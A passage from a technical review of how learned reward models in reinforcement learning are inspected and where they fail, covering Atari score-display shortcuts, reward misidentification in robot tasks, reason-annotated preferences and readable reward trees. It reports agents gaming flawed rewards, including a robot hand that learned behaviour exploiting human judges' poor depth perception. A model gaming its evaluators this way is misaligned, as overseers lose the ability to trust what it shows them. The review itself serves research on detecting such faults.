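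Automatic searches help only partly. Wehner and colleagues' diversity criterion compares pairs by their lengths, starting times and directions of change, but not by the behaviour they contain, so a set of explanations could score well on diversity without ever showing the agent using the fire extinguisher.

Other systems look for alterations where the learned reward is uncertain or disagrees with an expert. *CRED* (2026) samples several reward functions that fit the data so far, trains a policy on each, and asks a person to compare the trajectories that would best distinguish between the reward functions. *CREStE* (2025), a navigation system, generates alternative paths where its planned route differs from an expert's. An operator marks the unwanted paths, and the system retrains its reward on them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature that its demonstrations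 left unclear and asks for new demonstrations, so the person doesn't have to identify it.

All three methods are designed to improve a reward rather than explain a finished one, but a tester could use the same idea and search for cases where plausible rewards disagree. This search wouldn't have found the CoinFlipGoal shortcut, because the true rule and the shortcut agree on every route to the goal. They would disagree only if the search could also change the environment.

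A reward network trained on altered examples can still fail on similar alterations. The *RoboReward* team trained their reward models on examples of wrong and nearly correct behaviour, which they created by relabelling recordings of successful robots. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, one of these models gave wrong-drawer runs an average score of 0.95, the same as successful runs.

### Tests on people

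No published study appears to have tested Wehner and colleagues' explanations on people. Wehner acknowledges that showing someone 800 examples isn't practical. At 30 seconds each, they would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. People may need far fewer, since they usually learn better from a few examples than neural networks do, but nobody has measured how many.

The closest evidence comes from explanations of agents. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) generates an earlier state from which the agent would have taken the action the user expected. In a user study, these altered states made participants significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused the agent to fail, and reduced their mental effort. This supports the idea that people can learn from well-chosen alterations. However, the participants knew that the agent had failed and were looking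 for the cause, while someone inspecting a reward network before training a policy has no failure to start from. The participants' trust also increased, which would be a disadvantage if the explanations covered only situations where a faulty reward happens to be right.

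## Atari reward networks that rely on the score display

Most Atari games show the score on the screen, and the true reward is computed from that score. A reward network that takes the screen as input can therefore use the displayed score to predict the reward. Michaud and colleagues trained reward networks on Breakout and on Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, and picks up divers before the air runs out. The Seaquest network relied heavily on the displayed score.

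Both reward networks were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Their only input was s', the stack of four 84 by 84 grey frames described earlier. They learned by regression from the games' own labels, which were 1 for a step that scored and 0 otherwise.

In the occlusion maps for Breakout, the ball was the most consistently salient feature. This is what one would hope for, since a network can safely output 0 when the ball is far from the blocks and should output 1 when it is close to and moving towards them. In Seaquest, the researchers were surprised to find that the most consistently salient region was the score display.

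### Why the timing of the display matters

Breakout shows a score too, but the two games update it at different moments. Seaquest changes the display in s', the same state that earns the reward. Breakout changes it one step later. Suppose a hit takes the Seaquest score from 40 to 60, and a broken brick takes the Breakout score from 3 to 4:

| Step | True reward | Seaquest display | Breakout display |
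|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hit | 0 | 40 | 3 |
| The hit | 1 | 60 | 3 |
| One step later | 0 | 60 | 4 |

A Seaquest network can get every label right without recognizing digits, by outputting 1 whenever the score area differs between the two newest frames. This is easy for a convolutional network because its first filters receive all four frames together. A filter that subtracts the previous frame from the newest one gives zero wherever nothing has changed.

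In Breakout, the same rule would output 0 for the hit and 1 for the step after it, making two errors per brick, while a network that always outputs 0 makes only one. Regression therefore favours features that predict the hit itself, such as the ball's position and direction.

This explanation fits both games, but Michaud and colleagues didn't test it by changing the timing. One test would be to delay Seaquest's score display by one step and train a new network. If the explanation is right, the new network should depend on the submarine, its shots and its targets instead of the display.

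### Removing the score

Michaud and colleagues tested whether the networks needed the score display by removing it from both games and running the trained networks on the altered screens. The Breakout network still output 0 or 1 at the right times. The Seaquest network's output became far noisier, which confirms that it depended on the score area.

The noise also suggests that the network was doing more than detecting changes. A blank area never changes, so a pure change detector would have output a steady 0. The network may have combined the score with other parts of the screen, or responded erratically to a blank patch that never appeared in training.

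### What the policy returns show

The researchers next trained policies for 10 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using either the true reward or the learned one, with the score shown or hidden. The learned reward came from the networks trained with the score visible. All returns below are measured with the game's true reward, and the last column divides the learned-reward result by the true-reward result.

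| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |

In Seaquest, hiding the score display cut the return of the policy trained on the learned reward by 24% and that of the policy trained on the true reward by 47%, even though the true reward doesn't depend on what the screen shows. The gap between 540 and 1,746 therefore doesn't show that the shortcut reduced the agent's score by more than two thirds. Compared with a true-reward policy under the same conditions, the learned reward did better after losing the score display, its main feature.

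Breakout serves as a control because its reward network gave the same outputs with and without the display, so hiding the score can't have made the reward worse. The return of the policy trained on it still fell by 37%, more than in Seaquest. Some of these falls may have occurred because the score was also hidden from the policy, and some may be due to chance.

The shortcut also does not obviously hurt the agent while the score is visible. During a game of Seaquest, the score changes only when the agent earns points, so a network that detects the change rewards the right events. The 41% ratio in Seaquest is close to the 39% in Breakout, where the network relied on the ball. The same problems may have limited the policies in both games, such as small errors in the predicted rewards or situations the expert never encountered.

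Michaud and colleagues report one return for each case, without error bars or the number of training runs. Returns from policies trained on learned rewards can vary widely between runs. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked recordings of play. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) trained policies on a T-REX reward for Breakout with ten random seeds. The average return was 58.3 and the standard deviation was 42.4, or 73% of the average. If the Seaquest returns varied as much, one standard deviation would be roughly 400 to 500 points, well above the 172-point difference between 712 and 540. Kalra and Brown used a different training algorithm and a different kind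 of reward network, so this is a rough guide, but the variation is large enough to make single returns poor evidence.

The agent might have reached the hidden-score return of 540 even if the noisy reward no longer tracked good play. If the network's average output was above zero, an agent would collect more reward by staying alive, and a submarine that survives longer has more chances to score. Training a policy on a constant positive reward would show how much of that return an agent can get from survival alone.

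It is unclear from the published returns whether relying on the score display did any harm. A cleaner experiment would hide the score from the reward network but not from the policy, and repeat the training many times.

### From true labels to preferences

These networks learned from a true label for every step, whereas a network trained on preferences gets one label for a whole clip. It could therefore rely on the score display even in Breakout. Over a clip of 25 steps, the length that Christiano and colleagues used, a network that outputs 1 whenever the display changes will give almost the right total, even if each change comes one step late. The totals differ only when a hit falls at the edge of the clip. The delay would hardly affect the policy, since with a discount factor of 0.99 a reward that arrives one step late is worth 1% less.

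Training on rankings makes the displayed score even more informative. Brown and colleagues ranked whole runs from worst to best, then for most games trained the network on pairs of segments between 50 and 100 observations long. Each segment inherited the rank of its run, and the segment from the better run never started earlier than the other. The better segment would therefore usually show a higher score, so the network could predict the ranking from that number without detecting any change in it. The team hid the score because they were concerned that the network would rely only on the display, for example by detecting how many digits it had.

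The score would have predicted Ibarz and colleagues' program-generated labels almost perfectly, but human preferences follow it less closely. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors that getting shot was very bad, which the score may not reflect. In the racing game Enduro, the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. A network would need more than the score to predict these choices.

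None of these three teams reports training a preference network with the score visible for comparison. Michaud and colleagues showed that a reward network can learn to rely on the display, but no one has measured how often this happens in networks trained on human preferences.

### What the preference studies hid

All three teams had hidden the score before Michaud and colleagues recommended doing so in 2020. They differed in what else they covered:

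| Study | Hidden in every game | Also hidden in particular games |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Score | Beam Rider: enemy ship count. Enduro: speedometer |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Score | None listed |
| Brown and colleagues | Score and number of lives | Beam Rider: enemy ship count and sector number. Enduro: bottom half of the dashboard. Seaquest: diver count and oxygen meter. Hero: power level and inventory |

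Christiano and colleagues wanted the network to infer the reward from the events in the game, mainly to keep the test meaningful. An agent can learn to play well from a reward that depends on the score display, as long as the display stays visible. But its success would be weak evidence that the method could learn a goal in a setting with no scoreboard.

The end of an episode can also reveal part of the task, because games end when the player does badly. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. therefore didn't tell the agent when it lost a life or when an episode ended, so each game became one continuous episode. When a program supplied the preferences, it applied a penalty at those points in every game except Pong, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from the comparisons. Neither team lists the lives counter among the parts of the screen it covered, so a reward network might still have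 used the counter.

Hiding more of the screen also removes useful information. Christiano and colleagues' contractors were supposed to mark a Seaquest agent down for running out of air, but if the oxygen meter is hidden, the reward network's input contains little information that this is about to happen. The meter correlates with progress, but good players also watch it.

Reward networks can still learn something useful without these displays. When agents were trained on T-REX's learned rewards, the best of three runs averaged 747.3 in Seaquest and 221.3 in Breakout, while the best recordings used to train the reward networks had scored 600 and 32. Brown and colleagues also made occlusion maps of their networks by covering patches of 3 by 3 pixels with the background colour. In Seaquest, the maps highlighted nearby enemies and the player's submarine. This is more sensible than Michaud and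 colleagues' map of the same game, although the two networks also differed in training data and labels.

In other games, the masks left substitutes for the score on screen. The Enduro mask covered only the bottom half of the dashboard, and Brown and colleagues' maps show the network responding to the odometer, which was still visible. In Breakout, each missing brick represents points already earned, and a mask cannot hide the wall without hiding an essential part of the game. The network's output was highest for a screen with many bricks missing and lowest for an intact wall, and the maps highlighted mainly the bricks. Kalra and Brown, using reward models built as decision trees, likewise found that a Breakout reward learned with the score hidden favoured missing bricks over the event of hitting one.

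### Later benchmarks

Some later test environments include masking as an option. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a suite for testing methods that learn rewards or imitate experts. Its adapted versions of standard tasks are meant to remove indirect sources of reward information, such as episode boundaries and visible scores. The masking code covers chosen rectangles of the screen, which can include an enemy ship count as well as the score.

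Version 0.2 of seals, a package hosted on the same GitHub account as Michaud and colleagues' code, added score masking to seven Atari environments (HumanCompatibleAI, *Releases*). According to the package description, HumanCompatibleAI's *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, the Atari games have episodes of constant length, but most still show the score. Anyone testing a reward-learning method on these games therefore has to check whether their version masks the score.

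## Spurious features in rewards learned from preferences

The score display in Seaquest is a spurious feature because it correlates with the reward in the training data but isn't what makes the play good. A causal feature is one that the true reward depends on, such as the distance between Reacher's arm tip and its target. Preferences do little to help a network separate causal features from spurious ones, because any difference between two runs could explain why a person chose one of them. Hwang and colleagues point out that each comparison supplies at most one bit of information.

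Tien and colleagues define reward misidentification as learning a reward that predicts held-out preferences well but produces bad behaviour when an agent maximises it. This can happen when the network relies on a spurious feature, or when it uses a causal feature but learns a relationship between that feature and the reward that holds only in the training data.

### Overfitting and goal misgeneralisation

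Testing a reward network on held-out comparisons detects overfitting, because a network that has memorised its training comparisons is less accurate on new ones. It doesn't detect misidentification, because the held-out runs usually contain the same spurious correlations as the training runs. The error appears only when an agent maximises the reward and reaches situations that neither set covers.

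Goal misgeneralisation is a fault in the policy, where the agent trains on the correct reward but learns to pursue something that correlated with it during training. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, give the example of the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training and agents can learn to run right instead of going for the coin. Inspecting the reward function would not reveal the problem, because the reward function is correct.

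### Accurate rewards and failed policies

Tien and colleagues studied misidentification in Reacher and two other simulated robot tasks. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they ran an expert policy with 0% to 100% random actions. A program then used the true reward to label every pair of the resulting 324 runs, which gave 52,326 preferences. The test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs.

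They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the learned reward | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success rate, policy trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
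| Learned return, policy trained on learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return, policy trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True return, policy trained on learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True return, policy trained on true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |

In every task, the learned reward gave the failing policy trained on it a higher return than the successful policy, which suggests that the reward, not policy training, caused the failures. The Reacher arm folded up and spun. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. The scratching robot kept its tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles.

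The Reacher network distinguished good runs from bad ones in the test set. It correctly scored a run with a folded arm below one that reached the target. But it scored folding the arm and spinning fast far above both, and the test set had no such runs.

More comparisons didn't solve the problem. In Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6% and the success rate from 4% to 10%, but the policy's average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The larger dataset is less varied than its size suggests, because all its comparisons are among the same 324 runs.

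Half Cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run forward, was a partial exception. The learned reward was misidentified when trained on 780 comparisons but roughly matched the true reward when trained on 7,140 or more. The true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives directly as an input.

### What gradients and feature ranges revealed

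To find out why the policies failed, Tien and colleagues ran the policies' rollouts through the reward networks and plotted the gradient of the reward with respect to each input at every step. They also plotted how much each input varied over the rollout. The second plot matters because a feature's effect on the reward depends on both its gradient and how much it can change.

Suppose a network adds 0.02 to the reward for each unit of joint velocity and subtracts 2 for each metre of distance to the target. Moving the arm tip 0.2 metres closer gains 0.4 per step, while spinning at a velocity of 50 gains 1 per step. Something similar happened in Reacher, where the training data had a slight surplus of states with both high velocity and high reward, so the network learned a small positive weight on velocity. The range plot shows that the spinning arm reached velocities so large that this weight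 was worth exploiting, though it looks minor on the gradient map alone.

In Feeding, the fault involved a causal feature, the spoon's position d relative to the mouth along one axis, which is negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward falls with distance, so it contains a term like −|d|. In most training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where −|d| equals d, so a network that rewards d fits these runs perfectly. If the spoon goes 10 cm behind the mouth, −|d| is −10 but d is +10. The gradient map showed a nearly constant positive gradient for d, whereas the correct reward's gradient would have turned negative as soon as the spoon passed the mouth.

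The Itch Scratching network made the same mistake with the tool's position, and its large weights on the movements of two arm joints explain the circling.

Interpreting the sign of a gradient requires care even when the features have names. Tien and colleagues noted that the Reacher network rewarded one of the two torques at nearly every step, although the true reward penalises torque. But the true reward subtracts the square of the torque, so its gradient is −2 times the torque, which is positive whenever the torque is negative. A positive gradient is therefore an error only if the torque is positive at that step. The Feeding diagnosis is stronger because it depends on whether the gradient changes sign where it should.

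These maps were also easier to read than they would have been before policy training. Joint velocities are moderate in the original training runs, so a small weight on them looks harmless, and a positive gradient for the spoon's position is correct as long as the spoon stays in front of the face. To find either fault before training a policy, an inspector would have to go beyond those runs, for example by multiplying each gradient by the largest value the robot can physically reach, or by placing the spoon behind the head and checking whether the gradient reverses. Both tests can reveal errors in a network that scores 97% on held-out comparisons, but only if the inspector suspects the right feature.

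### Distractors, noise and missing information

Eight of Reacher's thirteen inputs have no direct role in the true reward: the sines and cosines of the arm's angles, the joint velocities and the target's coordinates. Tien and colleagues call such inputs distractors. Removing all eight greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as they put distractors back.

Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the network's main error was in how it used the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. That feature is causal, so it stayed in the input, and the data still had too few runs that passed behind the head. Identifying the relevant features doesn't establish whether the network should reward a difference or its absolute value.

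A larger network may have helped with this. Feeding was the only task in which larger reward networks steadily improved the policy, and only with all 52,326 comparisons. In a later Feeding experiment, a policy trained on a learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% in the table above. The later reward probably came from a larger network, since its reported distribution shift value is identical to that of a network with three layers of 256 units.

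In the Itch Scratching task, the robot has to touch the right area, move the contact point by a minimum distance and keep the force below a limit. The reward network received all the measurements needed to detect a scratch, but it failed even with more data, more capacity, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance improved dramatically only when Tien and colleagues added a single input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. A gradient map can show that a network responds to arm movements, but not that it lacks a scratch detector.

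Tien and colleagues simulated label noise from people who choose at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula (which mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs), people who give less weight to earlier steps, people who skip pairs of poor runs, and people who make mistakes 10% of the time. In all these cases, test accuracy stayed high while policy performance collapsed. A network with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than one that was trained on less data and had an accuracy of 98.5%.

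The EPIC distance to the true reward can be just as misleading if researchers measure it on the wrong data. In Feeding, these were the distances for rewards trained on labels with and without noise:

| Transitions used for the comparison | Noisy labels | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| From reward training | 0.136 | 0.165 |
| From policy training | 0.164 | 0.130 |

The noisy reward looks better on the data it was learned from but worse on the behaviour it encourages. Anyone who used this distance to choose a reward before training a policy would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

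Missing information caused the most complete failure. When the reward network's inputs left out what happened to the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it, and its success rate was 4%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded 99% of the time. A policy can learn to move carefully without observing spills if its reward penalises them, but a reward network has to detect spills in order to penalise them. The reward network's gradients showed extra weight on the spoon's position and on irrelevant arm movements. A reader could notice those weights on a gradient map, but the map wouldn't show food because the network had no input for it.

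Tien and colleagues tried two remedies that didn't work. The first subtracted a penalty from the reward when the agent's transitions looked unlike the reward's training data, but the agent exploited the combined reward, with even worse results. The second repeatedly collected runs from the latest policy, labelled them and retrained the reward. After 50 rounds, test error was very low but the policy was still poor. This is surprising because Ibarz and colleagues found persistent loopholes in Atari only when they stopped collecting feedback. Tien and colleagues call their own test preliminary, so it doesn't rule out continued feedback as a remedy.

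### Confusion in fixed datasets

Chen and colleagues studied the same problem, which they call reward confusion, in datasets collected entirely before reward learning began. They built six gridworld tasks called Confusing Minigrid. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and becomes calm when it stops. If the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success well, even though the water would become calm wherever the agent stopped. In the other three tasks, the misleading cue is the usual location of the goal or door, or the usual colour of a key.

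Chen and colleagues limited poor runs to 10% of each dataset because serious failures are harmful in real settings and so would be rare in real data. This limit excludes many of the runs that could correct the reward, such as those in which the agent stops in the wrong place.

Their method, IMPEC, spends part of the labelling budget on building a ranked list of runs:

1. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, so it can represent many reward functions that fit the data so far.
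2. The program picks the run whose place in the ranking would reduce this uncertainty most.
3. A few comparisons with runs already on the list determine where the new run belongs.
4. The program adds a preference for every other pair that the new position settles. If A beats B and B beats C, for example, it adds that A beats C.

In a task where the agent has to cross a row of lava, policies trained on ordinary preference rewards averaged a return of 8.70, with a standard deviation of 12.83 over five runs. IMPEC averaged 17.65, with a standard deviation of 1.97. Ordinary training had a large spread because some networks learned the misleading cue and others didn't. In a separate experiment with 25 runs per method, ordinary training failed six times and IMPEC failed twice.

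The evidence that IMPEC works better is weak. The p-value for that difference in failures was 0.082, and only one of the six tasks had a p-value below 0.05. Every method did poorly at finding the right door. But the variation between runs matters for inspection. If the same data and training procedure produce a sound reward in 19 runs and a confused one in six, we learn little about one network by checking another.

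Ordinary training improved with more data here. It still failed occasionally with 900 comparisons and became as consistent as IMPEC with 1,500, ten times the number of pairs IMPEC started with. This contrasts with Tien and colleagues' results, probably because extra comparisons help only when they include runs that separate the causal feature from the misleading one. IMPEC has the same limitation because it can only select from existing runs.

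### Stating a reason for each preference

Hwang and colleagues tackled the problem by adding information to the labels. In their main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, size and colour always went together. In the Pick task, the larger cube was always red. At test time, they swapped the colours.

With camera images as input, a network trained on Pick preferences alone was 83.3% accurate on the original colours and 16.7% accurate after the swap. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if size had no effect on the network's answers and swapping the colours reversed every one. Random guessing would have been about 50% accurate. In a similar task that involved pulling the cube, accuracy fell from 100% to 5.3%.

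A saliency map would be a poor way to find this fault, because it will highlight the cube whether the network depends on the cube's size or its colour. Swapping the colours shows which of the two the network depends on.

The team's method, ReCouPLe, attaches a short reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A fixed language model turns the reason into a vector ψ and the task description into a vector θ. A trainable network turns the run τ into a vector φ(τ), and the reward for the whole run is the dot product φ(τ)·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ(τ) into a part along the reason's direction and a remainder at right angles to it:

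φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward then splits into φ∥·θ, which the stated reason should explain, and φ⊥·θ, which covers everything else. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss only to φ∥·θ. The stricter of two versions also penalises the squared difference in φ⊥·θ between the two runs. A third term keeps φ∥·θ from dominating the reward.

In a two-dimensional example, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6), and let the preferred run have φ = (2, 3) and the other φ = (1, 1). The reason's part of the reward is 1.6 for the preferred run and 0.8 for the other, and the remainders are 1.8 and 0.6, respectively. Ordinary training would use the total difference of 2.0 and predict the preference with 88% probability. ReCouPLe uses only the 0.8 difference in the reason's part, which gives 69%, and adds a penalty based on (1.8 − 0.6)² = 1.44. Training therefore increases the reward difference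 along the reason's direction and reduces it elsewhere.

The table shows accuracy on Pick with images after the colour swap, for networks trained on two or four tasks together. The looser version of ReCouPLe only encourages the reason's part to differ more than the remainder does.

| Method | Two tasks | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 29.0% | 80.7% |
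| ReCouPLe, strict version | 70.7% | 96.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 43.3% | 96.0% |

The method in the second row received the same reasons and did worse, so the split itself helps. In tests that used object positions, sizes and colours instead of images, removing the penalty on the remainder cut average accuracy after the swap from 87.2% to 72.6% with two tasks.

However, the projection alone doesn't force the network to learn about size. Every pair in these tasks has the same reason, so in a single task the network could place redness along the direction labelled "the cube is larger" and still satisfy the loss. Training on all four tasks makes this harder, because the larger cube is blue in two of them and the same direction has to explain the preferences in every task. This variety probably accounts for much of the improvement from 70.7% to 96.0%. A result for ReCouPLe trained on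 a single task would show how much the reasons achieve without it, but Hwang and colleagues don't report one.

The method still worked with some imperfections in the reasons. In the tests without images, the strict version scored 78.3% on Pick after the swap when only a quarter of the preferences had reasons, compared with 54.0% for a network trained on Pick preferences alone. Using 16 different phrasings raised its accuracy from 82.0% to 86.7%. In another set of tasks, the background colour matched the preference during training. After a swap, a network trained in the ordinary way was 23.3% accurate on a pushing task, compared with 79.3% for one trained with the looser version of ReCouPLe.

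All the experiments were simulated, and programs generated both the preferences and the reasons. For the cubes, the reason was always correct by construction. In the more varied tasks, the program sampled each reason from the components of the true reward, favouring those that contributed most to the difference between the runs. People may give vague reasons, leave out the decisive one or invent one afterwards. ReCouPLe would then train the network to base its reward on the wrong thing.

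### An accurate average with a hidden failure

The robot reward model Robometer, which confused one drawer with another, shows how a good overall score can hide a specific failure. As Luo and colleagues point out, the overall score is an exact weighted average of its scores against each kind of failure. Wrong-drawer runs made up 17% of the failures, so

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

where 0.54 is the score against wrong-drawer runs and 0.91 the score against all other failures. Even if Robometer had always ranked the wrong drawer above the right one, the overall score would still have been about 0.76.

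The problem also appeared on a physical robot arm. Luo and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran each type of policy 120 times on the arm. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. That rate rose to 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores but only to 10.0% after training on the simulator's record of success. Both kinds of training improved the success rate.

The mismatched videos and instructions that Liang and colleagues used in training may explain the confusion. A network can often detect such a mismatch from the type of task, such as opening a drawer or stacking a block, without identifying which drawer or block is involved. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

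### Labels from people

There is less evidence from real human preferences. In some of their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues used labels from human contractors instead of labels generated by a program. The human labels led to clearly worse play in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and to better play only in Beam Rider. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The learned rewards then trapped agents in "reward pits", the paper's term for repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Movement in a promising direction often accompanies progress, but an agent can repeat the movement without making any.

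Ibarz and colleagues looked for such errors by plotting the learned reward against the game's reward, each summed over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two rewards agree, the points should fall on a straight line. In Q*bert, human-trained rewards did not capture small differences over 25 steps but matched the game's reward well over 1,000. In Montezuma's Revenge they failed to match it, partly because people penalised deaths and the game's score does not. People may have been right to penalise them. Only one run was available for each human-trained reward, and the plot can be made only when the true reward is known.

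Human labels can also contain systematic errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a case from Christiano and colleagues in which a robot hand had to grasp objects. The human judges had trouble seeing depth in the video, and the robot learned behaviour that exploited this. The researchers added visual cues to make depth easier to judge. Held-out accuracy can't reveal this kind of error, since a network that reproduces the judges' mistake will score well on their other labels.

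Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three robot reward models with human judgements of real robot runs. The models ordered pairs of runs correctly 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time for using tools, against 50% for guessing. In one of the team's own recordings, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, and all three models kept increasing the reward. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models give too much weight to signs of progress that only correlate with success. None of the three models was trained on human preferences, so this isn't quite the failure that Tien and colleagues studied. Comparing the models with human judgements was enough to reveal it.

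Some researchers look for gaps in the human input before trusting the reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If people cared about a feature and controlled it, its values should be similar each time. A wide spread suggests that they ignored it or couldn't attend to it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use the same test to choose which pairs of runs to show people. They discard what the demonstrations implied about the neglected features and ask people about those features instead. In a user study, this brought the learned reward significantly closer to the intended one.

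Both methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of named features, which is a much easier setting than one where a deep network computes the reward from images. They would also have trouble with the coloured cubes, because if the larger cube is red in every demonstration, colour is perfectly consistent and the spread of its values does not show that it is spurious.

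## Reward models built to be readable

The methods so far try to work out what an opaque network rewards. An alternative is to restrict the reward model to a form that people can read, such as a small decision tree, a weighted sum of named features or a short program. Russell and Santos also used decision trees, but theirs approximated an existing reward function, and an agent would still have trained on the original. When the tree itself is the reward function, the agent trains on the same rules that the reader sees, so there is no approximation error. The rules may still be wrong, and the reader may misunderstand them.

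### Growing a reward tree

A reward tree sorts each transition by asking yes-or-no questions about its features, such as whether an aircraft's altitude is below 50. Every route through the questions ends at a leaf, and all transitions that reach the same leaf get the same reward. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, introduced a way to learn such trees from preferences. Bewley and four other researchers then refined it in *Reward Learning with Trees*. The refined method has four stages:

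1. Estimate a return for each trajectory from the preferences alone, ignoring what happened in it. The Bradley-Terry formula gives higher returns to trajectories that won more of their comparisons.
2. Spread each return evenly over the trajectory's steps, and set each leaf's reward to the average over the steps that fall in it.
3. Grow the tree by splitting one leaf at a time. The program tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences.
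4. Prune the tree by merging leaves, and keep the version with the best balance between wrong predictions and number of leaves.

In symbols, the reward of a leaf is

r = Σ nᵢ(gᵢ / Tᵢ) / Σ nᵢ

where gᵢ is the estimated return of trajectory i, Tᵢ is its length and nᵢ is the number of its steps in the leaf.

Suppose two 10-step trajectories have estimated returns of 8 and 2, so their steps are worth 0.8 and 0.2 each. The better trajectory spends 6 steps in leaf one and 4 in leaf two, and the other spends 2 and 8. The leaf rewards are then

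Leaf one: (6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.65

Leaf two: (4 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2) / 12 = 0.40

With these rewards, the predicted returns are 6 × 0.65 + 4 × 0.40 = 5.5 and 2 × 0.65 + 8 × 0.40 = 4.5. The tree still ranks the trajectories correctly, but the gap between their returns has shrunk from 6 to 1 because each leaf contains steps from both trajectories. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of preferring the better trajectory falls from 99.8% to 73%. The splitting rule counts only wrong orderings, so it doesn't penalise the smaller gap.

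Bewley and Lecue chose averaging because it was more robust to small changes in the data than the alternatives they tried. It also makes a leaf's reward easy to trace back to particular trajectories. But if good runs usually pass through some state on the way to the goal, that state gets a high reward whether or not it contributed anything, so averaging is very susceptible to spurious features.

### Aircraft handling with about 20 leaves

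*Reward Learning with Trees* tests its method on an agent that flies a simulated jet relative to a second one. In Follow, the agent must turn and fly in formation with the other jet. In Chase, it must keep an erratic jet close and in sight without dropping below a safe altitude. In Land, it approaches a runway. The tree can split on any of 30 features, such as distance, altitude and roll angle, which the team designed with the help of aerospace engineers. In each run, a program generated 1,000 preferences from a known true reward.

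The table shows how much performance an agent lost by using the learned reward instead of the true one. A value of 0 means no loss, 1 means the agent did no better than random actions, and a negative value means it did better than with the true reward. Each figure is the median of ten runs. The original splitting rule, used by Bewley and Lecue, minimises the variance of the estimated rewards within each leaf.

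| Task | Neural network | Tree, new splitting rule | Tree, original splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

Making the reward model readable reduced performance, but only modestly with the new splitting rule. The trees had about 20 leaves, and their performance held up until about 20% of the preferences were wrong.

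The trees did worst on Follow, even though it has the simplest true reward, a weighted sum of three features. This makes sense because a tree can only approximate a slope in steps, and each step needs another leaf. The team suggests that the gap between trees and neural networks narrows as the true reward becomes more complex, though three tasks are too few to establish a trend. On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the preferences more accurately than the networks but still produced worse policies.

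The researchers then read their best Chase tree, which had 17 leaves. The true reward penalises deviating from a distance of 20 from the other jet, losing sight of it and rolling, and subtracts 100 for flying below an altitude of 50. The tree had an altitude threshold very close to this limit, and the agent broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. But the smallest distance threshold in the tree was 43.3, so nothing in it marked 20 as the ideal. The tree also used features absent from the true reward, such as a penalty for moving away from the other jet. That penalty may have been useful shaping, since this tree did slightly better than the true reward.

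The low-altitude leaf contained 30 steps from only four trajectories. In all 49 comparisons between a trajectory that visited this leaf and one that visited the neighbouring leaf instead, the labeller preferred the one that visited the neighbouring leaf. Another leaf had a high reward because of a single step from one good flight, taken when the other jet was more than 73 units away. Someone who distrusts a rule can look up the comparisons behind it, which is hard to do with a neural network because every comparison affects many weights.

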